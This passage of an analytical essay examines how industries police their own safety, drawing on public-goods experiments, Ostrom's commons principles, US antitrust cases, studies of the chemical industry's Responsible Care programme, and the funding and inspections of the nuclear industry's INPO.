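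| Careful members | Careless members | Value of the mark | Careful firm's net gain | Careless firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20.0 | 8.0 | – |
| 10 | 3 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 11.8 | −0.2 | 7.8 |

The mark survives with six careless members, but with a seventh the careful firms lose money and one of them leaves. Its departure makes the mark worth even less to the firms that remain. Eventually only careless firms hold the mark, customers pay nothing for it, and those firms leave too. Until then, careless firms gain more from the mark than careful ones do, so they have more reason to join and are slower to quit.

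Good audits can prevent this. Suppose the audit comes before a firm can use the mark and adds 3 to every applicant's costs. A careless firm now spends 7 for a chance at a benefit of 20, so it stays away if the audit catches more than 65 percent of cheats. A careful firm still gains 5. The benefit of the mark can therefore cover the cost of the audits that protect it, if customers care enough and the auditors are willing to fail a firm that pays them.

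Adverse selection is not inevitable. In the ISO 14001 study, facilities with the worst compliance records were no more likely to join than those with the best. Both groups had a predicted chance of about 1 percent, and facilities that had broken the rules about half the time had nearly twice that chance. The emissions results were less reassuring, because the cleanest facilities were the least likely to join.

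### Why safety is hard to sell

The main product of a safety body is an accident that doesn't happen, and firms that never paid benefit from that too. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, modelled the same problem for environmental programmes. In their model, n firms meet a standard of strictness θ, and the total benefit to society is

W = n[f(θ) − αθ − c(n)] + Nβg(nθ)

The bracketed expression is the gain from each member's product, which is its extra value to the buyer, f(θ), minus both the extra cost of making it, αθ, and the member's share of the club's expenses, c(n). The last term is the environmental benefit, weighted by β, that all N consumers receive whether or not they buy from a member.

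A club that serves only its average member ignores the public benefit. It stops growing when another member would raise everyone's share of the expenses, and it stops tightening its standard when buyers will no longer cover the cost. If the public benefit is large, the club ends up too small and too lax. Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that a government unable to control a club's size might leave the club to industry when the public benefit is small enough, and to environmental groups when it is large enough. Preventing a disaster that could kill people outside the industry seems closer to the case where the public benefit is large.

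A body can keep safety knowledge from outsiders, but doing so may also hurt its members. Suppose four firms belong to a body that knows how to fix a dangerous fault, and a fifth firm stays out. The fix would cut the chance of a serious accident at the fifth firm's plant from 5 percent a year to 1 percent. If each member would lose 100 through damage to its reputation from such an accident, withholding the fix loses the four members a total of 16 a year on average. The fifth firm's dues would be only 10. The members would do better to give the fix away than to withhold it, and the fifth firm, knowing this, can wait to get it free.

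If an accident would cost each member only 20, keeping the fix secret would cost the members a total of 3.2 a year, and they could credibly refuse to share it until the fifth firm paid. So a club can sell its knowledge of minor hazards more easily than its knowledge of hazards that threaten the whole industry.

A body can avoid some of this conflict by giving away the warning and charging for help in acting on it. It might tell every firm that a type of valve fails, then send engineers only to members. Fees can cover the cost of training, plant visits and comparisons with other members' results, and of certification if customers or regulators value the mark. They can't cover urgent warnings, research into hazards that every firm faces, or efforts to improve careless outsiders, because the body can't make those who benefit pay.

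Unless a few large firms gain enough to fund this public work, the body has to fund it from the surplus on services it can sell. In the five-firm example, spending 10 of each member's dues on shared safety requires a surplus of more than 6 per member. Doubling the safety work requires a surplus of more than 12 per member from the same courses and plant visits. A club can support some public safety work without a sponsor, but the amount depends on how profitable its other services are, not on how dangerous the industry is.

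## Can firms punish one another without outside authority?

In the five-firm example, where a payment of 10 brings each firm 4, a firm loses 6 by paying. A penalty of 7 for refusing makes paying the better choice. If the other four pay, the fifth firm nets 10 by paying and only 9 by refusing. If nobody else pays, it loses 6 by paying and 7 by refusing. Any certain penalty above 6 ends free-riding. If the body catches only three offenders in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20.

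Finding and punishing an offender costs money. Suppose it costs 5 to investigate the fifth firm and make it pay. Its payment is worth 16 to the other four firms together, so they gain by punishing it. But a firm that does the work alone spends 5 to gain 4, while the other three gain 4 each without spending anything. Economists call this second-order free-riding, leaving others to bear the cost of punishing free-riders. Also, once the fifth firm has kept its money for the year, punishing it recovers nothing, so punishment is worth the cost only if it changes what firms do next year.

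### What students do when they can punish

People are more willing to punish than this reasoning predicts. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, the same rate as in the five-firm example. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they saw each member's contribution and could then pay to reduce another member's earnings. One penalty point cost 1 token and took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of them.

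| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Groups reshuffled every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Groups reshuffled every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The students knew which round was the last. A selfish player would not punish in that round, and players who foresaw this would not contribute. Fehr and Gächter think that many people dislike being the "sucker" enough to pay to punish free-riders. But punishment was expensive at first. Groups that stayed together earned more with it than without it only from the fourth round on, and reshuffled groups only in the last two rounds.

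Some students also punished people who had contributed more than average, and a few said afterwards that they were taking revenge. Fehr reported in a later paper that misdirected punishment almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions. A safety body might therefore do better to use a disciplinary panel than to let rivals penalise one another.

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had seven groups of 12 people play a game for 30 rounds. In each round, every player chose to join either a community with sanctions or one without. Members of the community with sanctions could spend a token to add one token to another member's earnings or to take away three. Only 37 percent of players chose that community in the first round, but 93 percent did in the last. In that last round, its members contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the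 other community.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. The exceptions were Oxford and Warsaw, where members of the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more than other players. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players ended up in that community. Across the laboratories, only about a fifth of high contributors punished low contributors, so most cooperative players left the punishing to others (second-order free-riding). The system still worked, probably because a punisher could take three tokens from an offender by spending only one.

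A player who avoided the community with sanctions got nothing its members produced, but a chemical company that stays out of a safety programme still benefits from the industry's better reputation.

### Will a group pay for its own enforcer?

Suppose the five firms can hire an enforcer for 5, which members share equally. The enforcer makes every member pay its 10 but has no power over outsiders.

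| Number of members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 9.0 | – |

Two firms won't hire the enforcer because they would lose money, but three will because they would come out slightly ahead. A fourth firm gains 12 by staying out and only 4.8 by joining, so it stays out. If firms care only about money, the likely result is a body of three, with the other two firms benefiting for free. The three members stay because the body would collapse if any of them left.

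*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested this prediction in Amsterdam. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player had 20 points per round. In one version, each point contributed again returned 0.4 points to everyone in the group. Players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would make its members contribute all their points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. It cost its members 2 points in total. If three players formed it, each could earn 23.3 points and the outsider could earn 44, compared with 20 each if nobody contributed.

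Players formed an organisation in 43 percent of rounds, and average contributions were 10.6, compared with 5.0 in groups without that option. But 83 percent of the organisations included all four players. When only three were willing to join, they formed one 23 percent of the time. When all four were willing, they formed one 69 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent in the last five rounds. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to bind themselves while someone else free-rides, even if they would earn more by doing so.

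However, players gave up less by refusing than the theory implies. In groups that failed to form an organisation, players still contributed 4.2 points each on average and earned about 22.5. Three players who turned down 23.3 therefore gave up only about 0.8 points each. In a second version, where each point contributed returned 0.65, three willing players formed the organisation 37 percent of the time.

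This is good evidence that a small group will sometimes pay for its own enforcer, and that one prominent holdout may be enough to stop it. It is not evidence that the enforcer would do its job, because the computer took the members' contributions automatically. The rules for joining may matter too. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that only a few players formed a coalition under one of the arrangements they tested.

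Company executives may be less sensitive to unfairness than students, since they answer to shareholders who want the 23.3. Or they may be more sensitive, because the firm that stays out is a rival that can use its savings to win their customers.

### Paying for punishment in advance

A group can leave individual members to punish rule-breakers afterwards, or it can collect money beforehand for an enforcement fund. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two in a model where players copy whoever is doing better.

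In the main simulations, five players at a time could join a venture or stay out and earn a safe 1. Each contribution of 1 tripled in value and went to the other players, so each player netted 2 if everyone contributed. An individual punisher paid 0.7 for each free-rider and fined that free-rider 0.7. A supporter of the fund paid 0.7 in advance, whether or not anybody free-rode, and free-riders then paid a fine that rose with the number of supporters. If everyone in a group supported the fund, each player therefore netted 1.3, which is less than 2 but more than they would earn by staying out.

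The fund is wasteful when everyone behaves, but its accounts show who has not paid into it, so it can fine those players as well as free-riders. Without a fund, if everyone contributes to the venture, nobody can tell who would have punished a free-rider. Players who would not punish can become common without anyone noticing, and then free-riders can spread.

In the model, when the fund fined only players who failed to contribute to the venture, its supporters made up about a seventh of the population in the long run. When it also fined players who contributed to the venture but not to the fund, everybody ended up supporting it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013) ran a laboratory version in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* and similarly found that a fund emerged only when it could punish those who didn't pay into it. Individual punishment was more stable in the experiment than the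 model had predicted.

Results from other models differ on how general this is. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) supports it for populations in which people interact only with those near them. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) found that a fund could survive in such populations without fining the people who didn't support it. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) models a very large population, in which a matching fund that rewards contributors gets the punishment fund started and then disappears, much as a temporary grant could get airlines to start screening bags.

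The lesson for a safety body is to include the inspection budget in its dues, so that no firm can pay for the other services without also funding inspections. But Sigmund and colleagues also found that free-riders took over when players could not stay out of the venture. That is worrying because even a firm that declines to join a safety body shares its industry's reputation unless it leaves the business. Real firms can at least look ahead and negotiate, while the players in the model only imitate.

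### How villages pay for their own police

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight design principles from communities that had managed a pasture, forest or irrigation system for generations. She found that most of these principles were missing where local arrangements had failed.

| Ostrom's principle | Rough equivalent in an industry |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A definite list of members and of the hazards the body covers |
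| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Different demands for different kinds of plant |
| Users help to change the rules | Members vote on the code |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Inspectors on loan from members, or employed by the body |
| Graduated sanctions | A private warning first and expulsion last |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | An appeals panel |
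| Government recognises the users' right to organise | Competition authorities leave the body alone |
| In larger systems, several layers of organisation | Plant, company and national bodies that each handle their own problems |

Japanese villages that shared mountain forests and meadows combined monitoring with sanctions. They commonly hired detectives, who patrolled the commons on horseback in pairs and looked for people cutting grass or wood out of season. Detectives could settle a minor offence by demanding cash and sake, which they kept. For more serious offences, a village could confiscate equipment and, as a last resort, ostracise or banish a family.

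Mild first penalties are easy to impose, don't drive out somebody who broke a rule once in a bad year, and show everyone else that violations are noticed. Ostrom thought that people keep to a rule largely because they believe others are keeping to it, so monitoring also gives players in an assurance game the confidence they need to cooperate.

Letting the monitor keep the fines also reduces second-order free-riding, because the monitor gains personally from enforcing the rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined farmers for sending too many cows to the summer pasture kept half of each fine. But fines bring in nothing when everyone obeys, so a village that paid its monitor only from fines would lose the monitor once the rules worked.

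These communities still depended on the state. Fishermen at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia had their own rules about who could fish where, but the Canadian government did not recognise them, and Ostrom classed the arrangement as fragile. Officials can recognise the rules users have agreed simply by not overruling them, without providing money or force.

### Where rival companies differ

Companies usually can't see whether other companies are doing their safety work, whereas a detective can see a cow on the wrong pasture and the students in Zurich saw exactly what everyone had contributed. If an inspection has only a one in ten chance of catching a firm that skimps on safety, the penalty in the five-firm example has to exceed 60, six times the dues, to deter it.

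A voluntary body can't impose a penalty like that, because a firm can resign, unlike villagers who could not easily leave their village. The firm will pay a fine of 60 only if membership is worth more than that. The body could ask each member for a deposit of 60 and keep it if the firm cheated, with the courts enforcing the contract, but firms would first have to volunteer the deposit. A private body's power to punish is therefore limited by the value of what it can take away, so it depends on the members-only benefits that many safety bodies struggle to provide.

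Accidents are a poor guide to which firms deserve punishment. Suppose carelessness doubles a firm's chance of a serious accident from 1 percent a year to 2 percent. About 82 percent of careless firms will get through ten years without one, compared with 90 percent of careful firms. A body that punishes firms only after accidents will mostly be punishing bad luck. It therefore has to judge how firms work, and rivals can dispute those judgments indefinitely.

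The students also had equal stakes. In an industry with one dominant company, the smaller members may need that company more than it needs them. If each payment is worth 12 to the dominant company, it may be willing to pay to police the others, but nobody is well placed to police it. Expelling it would deprive the body of its largest contributor.

New companies are another difficulty because they haven't agreed to any rules and an industry normally can't keep them out, whereas villages restricted who could use the commons. A similar problem arises when a body covers only one country's firms but their reputation depends on firms everywhere. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* finds that punishment systems adopted by vote are at risk when the decision process doesn't match the scale of the public good.

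Large rivals have some advantages over students. They expect to deal with one another for decades, they employ people who can recognise bad practice, and their executives may care what their peers think of them, as nuclear chief executives seem to. Firms may also want to punish, since one that helps drive out a competitor can pick up its customers. This incentive could solve the second-order problem, but it also gives firms a reason to punish a rival that has done nothing wrong.

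### What American competition law allows

Courts are suspicious of private punishment because of this danger. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a firm harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

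The New York Stock Exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member, and gave him no explanation or hearing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this would plainly be an illegal boycott if ordinary competitors did it. The exchange's duty under federal law to police its members could excuse some otherwise illegal conduct, but not punishing a firm without giving it a chance to defend itself.

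*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) was more favorable to private bodies. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member, also without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, and held that the lack of a hearing did not settle the matter. The expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

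A safety body takes the least legal risk when it expels a firm that can do without membership, but then expulsion is hardly a punishment. If customers or insurers refuse to deal with non-members, expulsion becomes a serious threat, and the expelled firm has a much better case in court. The body might still win by showing that its rule makes products safer and that it applied the rule fairly, but it would have to pay for the lawsuit and risk triple damages.

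Firms also risk liability under competition law when they write the rules. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private fire-safety association whose electrical code many state and local governments adopted as law. When the association was about to approve plastic conduit, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which competition law permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in the result. A jury had put the plastic manufacturer's lost profits at $3.8 million, before damages were tripled.

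In that case, the Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers when fair procedures keep commercial interests from biasing them. It has been less receptive to agreements not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement among rivals to hold back a dangerous product could meet the same objection, especially if it also kept prices up or protected the leading firms.

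Antitrust law does not stop a body from inspecting its members, warning them privately or offering them training. It most restricts the sanctions most likely to frighten a large company, such as a joint refusal to deal with it. Congress has reduced some of the legal risk by limiting damages to actual losses for research ventures and standards organisations that notify the government, but the protection for standards organisations does not cover the firms that take part in them. Whether AI companies should get a broader waiver was disputed in 2026.

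Protection from antitrust law may depend on government oversight. In *Silver* the Court noted that the case might have been different if a public agency could have reviewed how the exchange treated particular firms. A body that wants to punish firms severely may therefore need a government supervisor, even if its members are willing to pay for all the policing themselves.

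## What happened when the chemical industry's code had no sanctions?

Responsible Care had no outside audits in its first decade, and the trade association behind it expelled nobody for breaking the rules. That makes it a good test of what competitors do when they agree on a code without penalties.

The code grew out of the industry's poor reputation in the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, while the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. According to the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. After the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called it an issue for the whole industry, and executives at rivals such as Dow agreed.

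The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership, so a company could avoid the code only by giving up the association's lobbying and other services. This is close to Olson's method for getting firms to support something they would not buy separately.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this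 requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association told members to move at the pace that was right for them. Its stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code. In practice, it took an approach that a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," contacting slow members and offering them help.

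The code might have worked without sanctions because members could put pressure on one another and share useful methods. The association held thousands of meetings a year, and it believed that its most effective form of pressure was the embarrassment of looking bad in front of other chief executives. But a 1995 study of 16 plants by Nash and Howard found that the code had most influence on firms that already had some kind of environmental programme.

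### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested the code using data from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The pollution figures came from the Environmental Protection Agency's public register of toxic emissions. Since some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, dividing the pounds emitted by the smallest accidental spill that must be reported to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so ten pounds of arsenic score 10 and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol score 1.

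Large plants usually pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year. They scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that level, then averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving more weight to the bigger ones. They counted a firm as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

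The firms that joined were larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. Members also polluted more than similar firms and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. This did not get worse with time, as the firms that joined or left after 1990 were much like existing members.

From 1990 on, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where one point is a standard deviation of plants' emissions around the expected level. Over six years that would add up to about a quarter of a point.

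King and Lenox also compared each firm's record inside the programme with its own record outside it. This stricter comparison removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms that join and firms that don't, but it relies on the few that joined or left after 1990. The estimate was again unfavourable to the programme, but could have been due to chance. They were therefore more confident that Responsible Care had not helped than that it had done harm.

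Before the code, in 1987–1989, the association's members and other firms were cutting their total weighted emissions at similar rates. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme helped reduce non-members' emissions, which would make it look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

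Defenders of the code could also object that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirty at the start. Members may also have been running out of easy improvements. The codes covered more than toxic emissions, and King and Lenox did not study accidents or how customers handled chemicals. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so slow improvement by members did not mean that their plants were getting dirtier.

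### Allowing for which firms joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised two problems with this evidence: the stricter comparison relied on very few firms, and some of the data on plants' output were poor. Plants were supposed to report the ratio of this year's production to last year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might write 8 or 80 instead of 0.8.

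They also wanted a better way to account for which firms chose to join, so they needed something that pushed a plant's owner to join without affecting pollution at the plant itself. For companies with several plants, they used conditions at the company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now takes Dow less extra work, because it has to do some of that work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed there. Comparing plants like this with similar ones whose owners had no such push should show the effect of membership.

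This method does not work for companies with only one plant, which made up about a quarter of the sample. An analysis of all plants instead used facts such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

In the version they published in 2013, they followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. It raised pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, by 15.1 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of this size would cancel out three to four years of that decline.

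One weakness of the method is that events in New Jersey might affect Louisiana. The programme would look better than it was if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, and worse than it was if Dow moved dirty production to Louisiana to escape the pressure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked whether their different ways of predicting membership agreed with one another, which offers some protection against this problem but doesn't rule it out.

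The size of the increase is also less certain than the published figure suggests. Their working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no average difference in pollution intensity between members and comparable non-members, and found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. In the unadjusted data, members' air pollution intensity fell faster than non-members'. The case against the code therefore depends a good deal on statistical choices. But neither study's main results showed that membership reduced pollution on average.

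### A better reputation without cleaner plants

The share-price evidence is much more favourable to the programme. Barnett and King found that accidents caused smaller losses for other firms after Responsible Care began, mainly when the accident was at a member's plant. Before the code, other firms' share-price losses were about 0.8 percentage points larger after an accident at a member company than after one elsewhere. That difference disappeared once the code was in place. After allowing for this, Barnett and King found no significant evidence of any further benefit to the industry.

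They think openness explains the result. Under the first of the six codes, companies gave thousands of plant tours and explained their hazards to local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved Chemtrec, its emergency advice centre. One city manager who visited an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, though he still expected accidents. People who already know roughly how dangerous a plant is have less reason to change their minds after a fire there or to demand new rules for every other plant.

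Barnett and King did not measure how much members told the public, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The government's register of emissions, which began in 1987, may also have made the whole industry less mysterious. But it covered both members and non-members, so it doesn't easily explain why the change appeared in accidents at members' plants.

Responsible Care therefore seems to have protected the industry's standing without making its members pollute less. It may still have changed their conduct in other ways. A plant can get better at preventing explosions or dealing with leaks while emitting as much as ever in normal operation, and neither pollution study covered that. Investors may have worried less about accidents because members were handling them better.

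### Why did the members stay?

Members stayed in the programme even though it protected firms outside it just as much. Olson would have expected them to leave. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* concluded that firms took part to keep a generally useful institution going, and Lenox explains how this can make sense for a company that cares only about profit. A large firm may believe that the programme would collapse if it left, and that it would lose more from the collapse than it pays to belong.

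Suppose an industry has 20 large firms, and its code survives as long as 12 of them belong. If the code collapsed, new regulation and public hostility would cost each of the 20 firms 30 a year. Membership costs 10. When exactly 12 firms belong, a firm that left would save 10 but lose 30 because the code would collapse, so all 12 stay. The other eight free-ride, paying nothing for the same protection, but they do not threaten the code.

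This works only while membership costs little. If following the code cost 35 a year, each of the 12 firms would prefer to let it collapse. A demanding code needs either more frightening consequences of failure or some other way to keep its members.

Responsible Care probably cost its members little. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox cited the low cost and the lack of any means of enforcement as reasons to question whether the programme could be effective. These features made the code ineffective, but they may also have helped it to survive.

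Members may also have been able to pressure one another. Chemical companies buy much of what other chemical companies make, and large ones could threaten to drop a supplier that ignored the code. Barnett and King mention this possibility but note that the evidence for it is a few anecdotes.

Towards Sustainable Mining, a Canadian mining programme, kept going by adjusting its demands. According to *Inside the Velvet Glove*, the programme became unstable after changes outside the industry made participation less valuable to companies. It lasted through a combination of "hollowing", which makes a programme less strict in some respects, and "fortifying". The membership list alone would not have shown these changes.

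### Did other industries do better?

Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members, which suggests that expulsion matters.

Lenox thinks that strict monitoring and penalties discourage poor performers from applying. Expulsions could also make the membership cleaner by removing dirty firms that had already joined. Either would help a programme's reputation, but only deterrence would avoid the need to catch each offender. With four programmes in three industries, it is hard to separate the effect of expulsions from the effects of the programmes' other differences.

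The ski industry's Sustainable Slopes programme looks more like Responsible Care. In 2004, Rivera and de Leon studied its effects on ski areas in the western United States. Barnett and King include this study among those in which participants had no better environmental performance than non-members and did not seem to improve faster. Barnett and King also cite a 2006 follow-up with Koerber, published after the programme had run for five years, among the studies that found no measurable improvement.

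Because ski resorts and chemical plants have little in common, this makes it less likely that the chemical results were peculiar to toxic emissions or to how King and Lenox measured them. But two weak programmes don't prove that every voluntary code will be weak, and the programmes with expulsions are a reason to think some won't be.

### What the industry changed

The chemical association had argued that self-regulation could reduce pollution at a lower cost to companies and society than government rules. But by 1998 some industry leaders were publicly saying that the results of Responsible Care were disappointing and that a gentle approach might not be enough. The association was also working on ways to measure performance under its other codes.

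The biggest change was that the association made outside certification compulsory. Before 2002, members did not need anyone outside the company to certify that they followed the code. Barnett and King report that new leaders took over the programme after 2000, partly because of research showing that it had not reduced pollution, and that some members were then disciplined for lax behaviour. They do not say how many, or whether any were expelled, and the article they cite for the discipline dates from 1998, before the new leaders took over, so their account is weak evidence that the association had become willing to punish members.

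King is more positive about the reforms. In an article from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King has an interest in that conclusion, and being credited with prompting a reform does not show that the reform worked. The emissions data in the two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they cover the old programme and cannot show how well the current one performs.

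There is reason to expect some improvement, because an auditor can catch a company that falsely claims to have a safety procedure, which self-grading could not do reliably. But an auditor can only check what a code requires. If a code asks for a plan to reduce waste and sets no target, a company can pass every audit with a good plan and mediocre results. Certification under ISO 14001, which works in much the same way, seems to have had at most a modest effect on American plants.

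### Free-riding or weak rules?

King and Lenox concluded that opportunism undermined Responsible Care. But a member that pollutes as much as an outsider is not necessarily cheating. A company whose emissions fell by 1 percent a year was making an "ongoing reduction", and its chief executive could honestly sign a form saying so. To show that members were free-riding on one another, we would need to know that the code demanded something costly and that some of them failed to do it.

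Free-riding by staying out is easier to establish, since most chemical firms never joined but still shared the benefit. It did little visible harm, as membership in King and Lenox's data rose by 30 in six years and the firms outside tended to be small. The prediction that free-riders would leave the body short of members and money was wrong in this case.

If the programme's rules were merely weak, members should have improved at about the same pace as similar firms outside it. Higher pollution among members would suggest that companies used the programme's good name as cover and relaxed once campaigners and regulators paid them less attention. The published estimate by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger fits this second explanation, although their earlier finding of no average difference fits weak rules better.

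The averages may also hide large differences between plants. In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme led a small group of plants to cut their pollution intensity, while a much larger group increased theirs. Free-riding could explain this, if a few leading companies did the work that kept the programme credible. But the same pattern could also appear if the code gave useful advice to some plants and placed no real obligation on any.

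The two explanations are hard to separate partly because one can cause the other. Executives of member firms sat on the board that ran the programme. An executive who expects rivals to ignore a costly rule has good reason to vote against it, or for a version so vague that nobody can break it. When potential free-riders write the code, they may free-ride by keeping its rules weak. If so, a promise of reliable inspections might have made members willing to accept stricter rules in 1989.

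Tightening the rules would show more clearly than studying members under lax ones whether the code was too vague or members were unwilling to pay for a stricter one. If vagueness was the problem, specific targets and outside audits should improve members' results without driving many of them away. If members were unwilling to pay, they would probably resign or press the association to weaken the targets. Responsible Care survived compulsory certification, which suggests that its members could have tolerated more checking than they accepted in the 1990s, but this was a fairly mild test because the certification didn't include targets.

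King and Lenox proposed that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", such as a government agency, independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press, rather than competitors. But outsiders can only judge companies if they have reliable information about them. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the government required plants to report their toxic emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

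## Why has the nuclear industry's safety body lasted?

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law requires it to. INPO does much of what the chemical industry's code left out in its first decade. It sends people from outside the company to inspect each plant, grades what they find, and has helped to force out executives who ignored it. Its members have paid for this since 1979. But a utility thinking of leaving has to consider its regulator and insurer as well as its fellow members, which makes it harder to claim that the industry polices itself without outside help.

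In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. INPO's *Our history* says the utilities founded INPO in response two months later. Little in their past suggested that they would manage to police themselves. Joseph Rees wrote in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. He is quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*, by the Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster and looked closely at INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

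### Who pays for it?

Each utility pays INPO according to how many reactors it owns, and a board of mostly utility chief executives approves the budget. The 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. In 2024 INPO took in $118.4 million, about 95 percent of it listed as contributions, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*.

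INPO's revenue in 2013 was $114.6 million. US consumer prices rose by about a third by 2024, so its income fell by roughly a quarter in real terms, though operators were also paying for fewer reactors. INPO spent more than it received in 2022 and 2023, but it does not appear to be running out of money, since it still had net assets of about $79 million at the end of 2024.

A utility also benefits directly from its dues, because INPO's advice can help it avoid expensive shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). At that price, membership would pay for itself if it prevented one such shutdown per reactor every ten years or so. Place has an interest in the figure, and acting on INPO's advice probably costs a plant much more than its dues. Still,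 only members get this benefit, and a consultant would struggle to copy it because much of it is advice from people who run other companies' reactors.

INPO had about 400 employees in 2010, including some 60 on long-term loan from utilities. It matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't do, so its inspectors tend to know as much as the people they inspect.

### How does an evaluation work?

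INPO evaluates every site about once every two years. In 2010 there were 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. Each inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third are plant staff who join for a single visit and can't come from the utility being inspected.

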